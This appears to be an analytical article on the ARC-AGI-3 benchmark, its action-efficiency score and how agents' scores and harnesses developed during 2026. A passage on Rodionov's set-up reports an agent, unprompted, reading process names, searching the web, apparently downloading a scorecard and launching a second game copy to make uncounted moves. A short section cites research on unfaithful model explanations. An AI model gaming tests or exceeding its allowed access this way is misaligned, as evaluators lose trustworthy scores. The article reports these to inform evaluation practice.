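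The Foundation uses hidden games that need only core knowledge, which is a good defence against memorised solutions. This can't make a model's background equal to a person's, and perhaps nothing could. A high RHAE therefore shows only that an agent needed little experience of these games, given what it already knew.

### Free computation

RHAE doesn't count the cost of reasoning, which can be high. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's best runs cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Each run covered 55 games, so the runs cost about $475 and $342 per game, or about 37 and 27 times the $12.78 per game attempted that the Foundation paid its human testers.

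The cost gap is smaller per solved game, because people often failed. At the 42% success rate for the public games, and including the $5 bonus, the Foundation paid people about $35 for each game they solved. Astra solved nearly every game in the cheaper run, so it cost about ten times as much per solved game. This ratio probably overstates Astra's relative cost slightly, because Astra played harder games, on which people would have failed more often.

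ARC Prize also estimates that a human brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, which would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. But the price of using Astra includes OpenAI's chips, buildings and any profit, while the estimate for the brain covers only electricity. The fees are a better guide to what an evaluator would pay.

With the standard harness, Astra scored higher at the maximum reasoning setting than with reasoning switched off, and the run cost about half as much. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but an agent that thinks before it acts may need fewer turns, and every turn costs money because the model has to read its notes and the new frame.

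ARC Prize argues that the score can leave out computation because most benchmarks already measure cost, whereas counting actions shows how much experience an agent needed. This is useful to know when actions are slow, expensive or hard to reverse, as in a laboratory experiment. But an agent can save actions by using more computation, which conflicts with ARC Prize's decision to use actions as the only measure of resources.

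An agent can search by brute force and still take few actions in the game. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a language model write a program that predicts how the game will respond to each action. The agent can then search for a solution inside the program, where moves don't count toward its score. On one level of ls20, the search examined 2,496 moves to find a 15-step plan. An agent that tried all those moves in the game would have scored almost nothing for the level.

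This is brute-force computation, but it differs from the brute-force search that RHAE is meant to penalise. The agent had to learn the rules to write an accurate program, while the graph explorer didn't need to know them because it searched the game itself.

An agent could also find the rules by brute force, generating thousands of candidate programs and keeping those that match everything it has seen. But computation can't entirely replace observation. If 16 items are equally likely to open a door, an agent can't work out which one does without testing any of them. RHAE still measures how many such tests an agent needed, even if it had unlimited computation to interpret them.

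An agent can still score well by brute force if it can search an exact copy of the game. It could try millions of moves in the copy, find a winning sequence and play only that sequence in the scored game. Its action count would be excellent even if it didn't understand the rules. RHAE is therefore meaningful only if evaluators prevent agents from making uncounted moves.

Even with honest counting, RHAE measures both learning and planning. Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the fifth level of ls20 with and without its search tools. Without them, the agent had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves it had recorded before the level, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. With the search tools, it took 65. If both counts were above the human baseline, the second run would score about 13 times as much as the first. Zeng and colleagues chose this single level as an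 illustration, but the effect also appears in their wider test. On the ten public games with the longest human baselines, removing the search tools lowered Claude Opus 4.8's RHAE from 72.9% to 59.2%.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that comparing an agent's efficiency with people's doesn't show what the agent learned. They recommend that evaluators report how much computation an agent used, but warn that this can't distinguish better reasoning from a larger search. Similarly, the costs on ARC Prize's leaderboard show how much a run cost, but not whether the money went toward working out the rules or searching for a route.

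## Telling an understood solution from a lucky one

A low action count can come from luck, recall or an uncounted search as well as from understanding. Telling these apart requires a definition of understanding and tests that measure more than the number of actions.

### A working definition

An agent understands an environment to the extent that it can predict the results of actions it hasn't tried, reach goals it wasn't pursuing while it learned, and cope when details change but the rules stay the same. In ls20, a player who understands the game knows without testing that a mismatched symbol won't finish the level. The same player could also produce a different symbol on request, or find a way through if a wall were moved.

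The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, not only on what it can do. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and returns the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that the only intelligence involved is the programmers'.

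Nobody could build this machine, but Block's claim was about the concept of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that is possible in principle. The size of the table does matter to an evaluator. In a game with four controls, a table of the outcomes of every 50-move sequence would need more than 10^30 entries, so an agent that correctly predicts the outcomes of randomly chosen sequences is almost certainly working them out.

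A table with one entry per state and action can be much smaller. By the rough count given earlier, the third level of ls20 has 204,800 combinations of state and action, which a laptop could easily store. If the graph explorer had time to try them all, it could answer any question about that level without any idea why symbols matter. This is why the definition refers to untried actions. The definition still leaves Block's question open, since an agent might meet all three conditions through a process that nobody would call understanding.

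### A replay program with a perfect score

The ARC Prize Foundation's replay program scores 100% on the public games by copying human play, which makes it a hard case for any measure based on efficiency. It wastes no actions on exploration, but it can't predict anything or pursue a different goal, and it would walk into a wall that someone had moved into its path. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation released it to show that an agent built with knowledge of the public games can score perfectly on them.

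ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", with a score of 95.3% on the public games. This may be the same program under the revised scoring, since the entry has the same date as the revision, but ARC Prize doesn't say so.

The replay program looks efficient because its action count leaves out the exploration that someone else did to find the solutions it replays. *ARC-AGI-3* avoids this by defining action efficiency as the number of turns an agent needs to solve a new environment "upon first contact with it". A count from any later encounter shows how well the agent can execute a solution, but not how it got one.

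An agent may also understand a game only because it was given written instructions. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), a vendor's account of its own system, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had produced. Unlike the replay program, an agent with a good manual might well predict untried moves and handle a moved wall. Its score would then be evidence that it understood the game, but not that it explored efficiently, because it didn't discover for itself how the game works.

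### The next level

ARC-AGI-3 tests transfer within each game, because later levels reuse and combine the mechanics of earlier ones. Later levels therefore reveal when an agent is relying on recorded search, which has to start a new map at every level. They also often reveal when an agent won the previous level with a wrong theory.

People usually pass this test, at least at the start. In ARC Prize's data on 50 plays of the five public games with complete records, 43 people cleared the first level and 40 of them also cleared the second. Only 28 finished the game, so people often get stuck later even after learning the early rules.

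A failure on the next level is therefore ambiguous, because the agent may have misunderstood the first level, or understood it perfectly but been unable to learn the new mechanic. Success is also ambiguous if the levels are so similar that the agent can pass by repeating a habit.

Transfer between games is a harder test. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers couldn't see at the time. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of tr87 with one of these, the Duke harness, and zero without it. On bp35, the model scored zero with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three the researchers worked with, so the tr87 result looks like a case where the harness did carry over to an unseen game, although the Foundation concludes that engineered harnesses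 don't. The two results show that success on one new game is a poor predictor of success on another.

### Altered instances

An evaluator can also change a game that the agent has already solved. Some changes, such as swapping two colours, should make no difference to a player who understands the rules. Others, such as blocking the usual route, should change what the player does. A useful test includes both kinds, because the replay program ignores the screen and would pass the colour swap, but a blocked route would stop it. The colour swap would cause problems for the graph explorer, which would treat every recoloured frame as a new state because its hash had changed.

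Sticky actions and Learn2Play's re-shuffled games are tests of this kind. Both expose agents that depend on a remembered sequence, but an agent that reacts well to each screen may pass them without representing the rules. Noise also makes the rules harder to learn, so a low score on a noisy game doesn't prove that the agent had only memorised the original.

### Prediction questions and new goals

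The most direct way to check an agent's world model is to have the agent predict what an untried action would do. StochasticGoose would fail this test because it can predict whether an action will change the screen, but not how.

Evaluators who ask an agent to predict the results of moves have to ask about moves that matter, because an agent can score well by always predicting that nothing will happen. If an object covering 64 cells moves to an empty part of a frame with 4,096 cells, only 128 cells change, so that agent gets 97% of the cells right. Evaluators should preferably ask about several moves in a row, because small errors build up. An agent that predicts each move correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, predicts a whole sequence of 20 moves correctly only 36% of the time.

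Prediction questions can also miss knowledge that an agent uses but can't report, just as a person may steer a bicycle well but explain steering wrongly. An agent can also describe rules correctly and still fail to use them well. The agent that listed the room rules in Haunted Inn, one of the Learn2Play games, could presumably have answered questions about them, but it still ran out of safe rooms.

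Setting a new goal tests whether the agent can use what it knows. After an agent has learned to reach the exit of a maze, the evaluator might ask it to push a particular block into a corner. An agent that had only learned a route would have to start again. But the graph explorer, if it had a complete map, could pass without any understanding by looking up a state with the block in the corner and following the recorded path to it. The test also can't show whether the agent would have worked out a hidden goal, because the evaluator states the new one.

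### WorldTest and AutumnBench

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tests in a protocol called WorldTest. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment with no goal or reward. It can reset the environment at any time and chooses when to stop. It is told what type of test will follow, but not the particular question. In the second phase, it acts in a version of the environment with a stated objective, and its score depends only on what it does there. The evaluator doesn't have to inspect the agent's internal model or judge an explanation, so people and programs can take the same test.

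AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. They include games in the style of Atari, simulations of growing plants and sandcastles, and the strategy game Nim. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent sees a sequence of frames with parts hidden, and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
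- In change detection, one of the rules changes during play, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for a premature one.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement without using resets.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the five models in the original comparison, with 27.5%. Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall. It got 55.8% for planning, 44.2% for masked frames (guessing would get about 17%), and 19.8% for change detection. In 12 of the 43 worlds, no model had scored any points on any test. The human score was 90.2%.

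Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They used the 80th percentile of the 20 scores as the human score, rather than the average, because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, the human score is therefore perfect if only five of the 20 people succeed. If 20 people guessed at random on every masked-frame problem, the human score would be perfect on about 23% of them. If each person had a 40% chance of solving each problem, roughly Opus 4.6's overall rate, it would be perfect on about 95%.

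Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true average for these participants is unlikely to be as low as 40%. But the human score was selected from 20 attempts, while the model had a single attempt, so the comparison shows that people can solve nearly all of these problems, not that a typical person does twice as well as Opus 4.6.

The way the models explored may explain some of their mistakes, although the human figures may also reflect the more successful players. Resets and no-ops each made up about 12.5% of the distinct actions that people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model in the original comparison. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Both actions can be good experiments. A no-op shows what happens without the player's help, such as whether a plant grows by itself, and a reset lets the player repeat a sequence with one change. After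 a reset, people repeated much more of their earlier sequence than the models did.

Limited exploration explains only part of the models' failures. Warrier and colleagues counted how many of the rules in each world's program took effect while the agent explored. People triggered 92.5% of them on average, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5% and Qwen3, the lowest, 69.3%. The models triggered most of the rules but still failed most of the tests. Their reasoning suggests that they often kept an inferred rule even after noticing evidence against it.

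Warrier and colleagues built a program with access to the true rules of every world in AutumnBench, and it scored well below the human figure on all three types of test. A low score can therefore come from poor planning or poor reasoning about hidden information, even in an agent that knows the rules.

Some high scores are also less impressive than they look, because a few of the worlds are so easy that a handful of random actions can solve them. And since the first phase has no limit on actions, an agent could explore by brute force and still do well afterwards, because WorldTest measures what it knows when it stops exploring. RHAE instead measures how much experience an agent needed.

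The wording of the prompt also affects the results. On 24 of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet's average ranged from 6% to 26% across four prompts. That range is large for a model that scores below 30%, although Warrier and colleagues call such differences modest, and with only 24 problems some of the variation is surely chance.

The newest of these results is for Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 30.2%, so the AutumnBench figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

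### The shape of the learning curve

Psychologists have long used the speed of improvement as a clue to how an animal solved a problem. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, and timed each escape. Over repeated trials the times fell gradually and unevenly, which he took as evidence that the cats were not reasoning. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, found that a chimpanzee might fail to reach some fruit, stop trying, and then suddenly use a stick or stack boxes to get it. He attributed this to insight.

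An agent that improves a little at a time might be strengthening habits. A sudden jump from failure to efficient play might mean that the agent has grasped the rule, or that it is replaying moves it found by search, which can produce an even sharper jump. For example, a program could play the first level of ls20 at random until it won, after 355 attempts on average, and then replay the winning moves. Its score would go from zero to perfect in one step. To tell this from insight, the evaluator would have to change the level after the jump and see whether the improvement lasts.

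Gradual improvement does not prove that an agent lacks understanding. An agent might learn a game's ten rules one at a time, understanding each completely, and its score would rise in small steps.

Averaging can also hide sudden changes. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, follows five models over 12 hours of work on 134 tasks. The average scores rise so smoothly that a simple formula fits them almost perfectly. The score after t hours is:

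S(t) = Smax ÷ (1 + (tmid ÷ t)^β)

Here Smax is the level the curve approaches, tmid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and β sets how steep the curve is. For Claude Opus 4.8, Smax is 0.55, tmid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93.

A smooth average like this can arise even if progress on every task is sudden. Suppose the score on each task stays at zero until the agent finds the solution, then jumps to full marks. If the agent eventually solves 55% of the tasks and the solution times follow a log-logistic distribution, the average follows exactly the same formula. Half of the solutions would arrive within 0.8 hours. Using the shape of the curve as evidence therefore requires looking at individual tasks and runs.

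### Stated reasoning

Unlike Thorndike's cats, language-model agents can write down what they are trying to do. A good account can reveal that an agent won with a wrong theory of the task or lost with a correct one, which the score doesn't show.

An agent's explanation of its solution may not be accurate. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons instead of mentioning the pattern. A game-playing agent might likewise repeat a move because it resembles something in its training data, then give a different, plausible reason for it.

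An evaluator can check whether an agent's written reasoning affects its moves by changing that reasoning. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the harness carries the model's entire reply into the next turn. The evaluator could replace a sentence such as "clicking moves the character" with a different theory and see whether the next moves change. If they don't, the sentence probably had little effect on the agent's choices. If they do, the agent uses what it has written, although it may also rely on things it has left out.

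A simpler check is whether the agent's moves fit its stated theory. If an agent says a wall is solid and then walks into it ten times, it has either misreported its theory or failed to use it.

### Three error patterns in 160 runs

In May 2026, ARC Prize used models' stated reasoning on a large scale. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs in which the two models played public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each game, asked the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to compare it with the models' reasoning, and had a person check the findings.

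In the most common pattern, the model noticed what an action did but failed to fit it into a theory of the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one control turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero. In cn04, it had worked out by step 23 that it should rotate a piece and then place it. But by step 60 it was trying to make whole shapes overlap and tracking a progress indicator that didn't exist.

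Forgetting may have contributed to such failures, since the later model GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all of cd82 once OpenAI's harness retained its earlier reasoning.

The analysis also found that the models mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a game about sand or about flooding areas with colour, and ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning that ls20 "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". The quotation only raises a possibility, but ARC Prize makes the stronger claim that such analogies came to determine which actions the model chose, so that it wasted moves testing rules from the wrong game.

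ARC Prize calls the last pattern "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game". Its best example is ka59, where Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported the active character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus extended its theory into a rule of clicking each target to fill it and never recovered.

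An agent with a wrong theory can still do well on a single level, as Opus did on the first level of ka59. Its published score for the game was 2.04%. The game has seven levels, so the first counts for 1/28 of the total, and Opus must have scored about 57% on it. That implies a human baseline of 28 actions. Judged by efficiency alone, this would look like a fairly good attempt at learning the rules.

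In ar25, the other example, Opus had a better theory but did much worse on the first level. It recognised by its fourth step that movements were mirrored and cleared the level. Its score of 0.15% for the eight-level game implies about 5% for that level, or more than four times as many actions as the baseline. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the axis of the mirror, but then came up with rules about punching holes that the game didn't have.

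ARC Prize treats both games as cases where an early win hid a missing or distorted idea. That fits ka59 well, but in ar25 Opus had read the first level correctly and found the new mechanic on the second, so its problem was holding on to a correct idea. The Decoder suggests that the analysis will support critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. The ar25 run is some evidence against a sweeping version of that view, since the model twice worked out how an unfamiliar game behaved.

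Some people get stuck in the same place as Opus. Of the seven human players in ARC Prize's data who cleared the first level of ka59, two never cleared the second.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. According to ARC Prize, Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In ar25, it described the mirror effect and then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both models' scores were too close to zero to show this difference.

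ARC Prize doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so its claim about which was most common is hard to check. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that prompted it to explain its interpretation and plans, which may have changed how it played. Coding agents also read the traces first, and they may have found it easier to notice a departure from the written strategy than to recognize that the alternative was sensible.

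Later models have scored far higher, so these runs are a poor guide to how often current agents make the same mistakes. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. In its reasoning, Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributes its lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. A wrong theory and a forgiving level could explain one efficient win, but they are unlikely to explain human-level efficiency over a whole game of six or more levels.

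## How language-model agents came to need fewer actions

Between March and September 2026, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, or to 99.9% with a harness that preserves more of the model's memory. Part of this rise came from better models. Harnesses also began to keep what a model had already worked out, and on the public games several teams had their agents write a game's rules as a program and use the program to plan.

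### Six months of scores

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly 20 times as high as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, according to Alberto's essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

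The lowest scores mostly reflect unfinished levels rather than slow play. Agents are stopped at five times the human median, so any level they finish earns at least about 4% of its possible score. An agent that scores 0.5% overall must have failed to finish levels worth at least seven-eighths of the total weight. In a six-level game, matching the human baseline on only the first level earns 1/21 of the score, or 4.8%. An agent that did this in about one game in ten and finished no levels in the rest would get Opus 4.6's score. Matching the baseline on the first three levels of every game would earn 29%, close to Opus 5's score, and matching it on the first five would earn 71%.

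OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This fits the completion data described earlier better than Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90%. The semi-private games are harder for people too, so Astra's 62.7% is probably above the average for first-time human players.

### What an agent forgets between moves

An agent saves actions only if it keeps what it learned from earlier actions. In the earlier example of a six-level game with 12 kinds of object, one of which is always the live button, an agent that remembers its results needs an average of 11.5 clicks for the whole game. An agent that immediately forgets each result guesses among all 12 kinds every time, so it averages 12 clicks per level, or 72 in total.

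Forgetting its conclusions hurts an agent even if it can still see its past moves. Suppose an agent has to work out the rule again before every move and gets it right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will play 20 moves in a row with the right rule only 12% of the time. When it gets the rule wrong, it may undo its progress or repeat a test.

OpenAI found that ARC Prize's official harness caused both kinds of forgetting in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 frames. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification,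 and Verification* notes that nine levels of the public games have human baselines of 300 actions or more. Even a model that matched the human baseline on one of those levels would have lost access to most of its play before finishing.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The second, compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long instead of deleting its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It generated less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game anew each time.

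The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score is for the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games used for Opus 5's score. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised its semi-private score by the same proportion as its public score, it would have scored about 22%, which is less than Opus 5. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that the published figures don't put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead.

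François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that developers build to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. But he considered general-purpose settings fair if the developer offered them to all its API users and had not made them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

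OpenAI has a financial interest in this result because it sells the service it recommends. However, the comparison used the same model on the same games, and ARC Prize later found a larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra with similar settings.

### Writing the rules as a program

A good memory preserves an agent's theory of a game, whether the theory is right or wrong. An agent that can write code can test its theory by turning it into an executable world model, a program that predicts how the game will respond to each action. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a system that does this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It works in five steps:

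1. The agent plays some moves and writes down its theory as Python code. The code works out the state of a level from the first frame, calculates how each action changes the state, draws the resulting frame and recognises a win.
2. A verifier replays the recorded moves in the program and checks whether the predicted frames match the real ones. If they don't, the agent revises the code.
3. A controller repeatedly asks the agent to simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules.
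4. The agent looks for a winning sequence of moves inside the program.
5. The agent plays the sequence in the real game. A helper program compares each new frame with the prediction and stops the sequence at the first mismatch, which then becomes evidence for the next revision.

The third step matters because many programs can fit the same few observations. Suppose pressing right moves a block from column 8 to column 12, then from 12 to 16, and then has no effect because a wall is in the way. A program that lists these three cases passes the verifier, and so does a program with a single rule, that the block moves four columns unless something is in its way. Only the second program predicts what will happen to a block in column 4, or on the next level. Rodionov bases this step on minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest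 combined description of the explanation and the data. His system relies on the agent's judgement of what is simpler instead of calculating lengths.

Unlike the graph explorer's record, a program that passes the verifier predicts what untried moves will do, though those predictions can be wrong.

Rodionov's agent played each of the 25 public games once, starting each with an empty workspace. It finished 15 games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, and finished 8 and scored 41.29% with GPT-5.4. The results varied widely from run to run. The agent scored 100% on ft09 with GPT-5.4 but only 57.80% with the generally stronger GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that the agent may sometimes commit to a wrong model too early and keep refining it instead of considering alternatives.

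An agent that can run code can look for ways around the test. In earlier versions of Rodionov's set-up, the agent could recover a game's real name from the list of running processes and search the web for it. In one run on dc22, it appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material. In another, it apparently started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded the results from these versions, then removed the names, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies. The agent used these loopholes without anyone suggesting them, so evaluators who let agents run code should inspect what the agents did as well as the scores.

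### Which parts are necessary

Rodionov's first system combined several ideas, so its score didn't show which of them helped. In July 2026, his follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third was prompted to simplify it, and the fourth added the verifier and a fixed structure for the code. All four could write and run Python at any time. The table shows their scores on the public games, in per cent.

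| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With a program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The model and reasoning effort often affected the score more than the version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% in the weakest setting to 73% in the strongest. Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, perhaps because maintaining it took effort away from playing the game. The full version with verification always scored highest, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with only a description.

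Small differences in this table are unreliable because each version played each game only once per setting. In the strongest setting, the version with verification scored 4.76% on r11l, while the version with only a description scored 90.56%. If both had scored 90% on that game, the version with verification would have led by nearly 6 points instead of about 2.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, requiring a program became almost unnecessary. At maximum reasoning effort, the version with only a description cleared all 183 levels of the public games and scored 95.97%. It used 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the combined human baselines. The version with verification scored 98.77% with 7,758 actions, but its weighted token cost was more than three times as high. A strong model that has a good record of the game and can run code evidently doesn't need instructions to maintain a simulator, at least on these games.

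Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, reached a similar result with a different system. Tycho stores every frame and action in files that the agent can search with Python. Using Claude Opus 4.8, they compared four policies for building a world model:

| Who builds the model, and when | Score | Levels completed (of 183) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07% | 157 |
| The playing agent, when it chooses | 85.36% | 162 |
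| A second agent, when the playing agent asks | 88.49% | 166 |
| A second agent, automatically after errors and at new levels | 83.07% | 162 |

With Tycho, Opus 4.8 scored 79% without being asked to build a world model, against 1.5% on the official leaderboard. The comparison is imperfect because Tycho played the easier public games and allowed much more computation, but the gap is so large that the searchable record and the ability to run code probably explain most of it. Letting the agent request a world model added another 9 points. When Lehmann and colleagues resampled the 25 games to test how much this gain depended on the selection, it ranged from 4 to 16 points. The differences between the three policies that built models could easily be due to the choice of games.

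The most accurate programs were not enough to produce the best play. With automatic repair, the program correctly predicted 88% of the moves that Lehmann and colleagues could check, compared with 16% when the playing agent decided when to ask for help. Yet the agent scored 5 points lower with automatic repair. It also had no usable program before almost half of its moves, and five of its games ended because they reached the limit on calls to the language model. These problems could also have lowered its score, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy was unhelpful.

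An accurate model of a game is of little use if the agent pursues the wrong goal. In one run of sk48, the second agent built a program that reproduced the game's movements exactly, but neither agent knew what counted as winning. They repeatedly guessed the goal from a picture at the edge of the screen. The program found a way to reach each guessed goal, but none of them won the level. The agent used 314 actions without completing a level.

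The game ka59, in which Opus 4.7 had cleared one level with a wrong theory, shows what a program can add. On the sixth level, GPT-5.6 Sol's program assumed that all pistons extend downwards. A search through all 6,888 states that the program could reach found no way to win, so the agent learned, without taking an action in the game, that a rule was wrong. It then guessed that pistons extend away from the surface they are attached to. The first move of its new plan also tested this guess, and the agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

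Lehmann and colleagues then tested their best policy with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on the public games with 7,766 actions, and Claude Opus 5 did so with 6,641. These scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, because both models' training data may have included the public games. Lehmann and colleagues had also used five of the games to develop Tycho. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from his agents, but acknowledges that a model could recognise a game from its pictures.

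Some published scores also benefit from repeat runs. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, scored 98.98% after replaying the games on which its first model scored below 80 and keeping the better result for each, whereas Tycho's scores come from one run per game. Ranking harnesses by their headline scores would therefore be misleading, even on the same 25 games.

### GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games

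ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations, much like the settings OpenAI recommended in July. Neither harness lets the model run code.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
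|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% score is the best of six runs, but the worst scored 96.7%, so selecting the best makes little difference. The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little.

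The bottom row suggests that preserving hidden reasoning explains only part of the gain. If the "none" setting turns reasoning off, the harness has no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score rises by more than 61 points. That gain would have to come from how the harness keeps and summarises the conversation. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this, and the model may still do some reasoning at that setting.

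Memory also reduced computation. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved with both harnesses.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human action efficiency, as the benchmark measures it. Astra is the first language model to do so on games that its developers couldn't inspect, so this result is much stronger evidence than the perfect scores on the public games.

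### Astra's notes and tools

ARC Prize also studied the notes that Astra carried from turn to turn. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Another note listed the coordinates of each operation's button. In wa30, a note recorded the turn number, the player's position and facing direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

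These notes are a small world model in text. They record the facts that affect what happens next and omit the thousands of irrelevant cells. The Standard harness relies on the notes to carry the model's conclusions forward, so errors in them would probably make later moves worse. This makes the notes better evidence of how the model plays than an explanation written after a win.

In a separate test, ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. Lehmann and colleagues describe PRO-LONG as adding every observation, action and outcome to one long log, which the agent searches with ordinary programming tools. Agents aren't asked to write a world model, but they sometimes do. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what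 it saw. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help.

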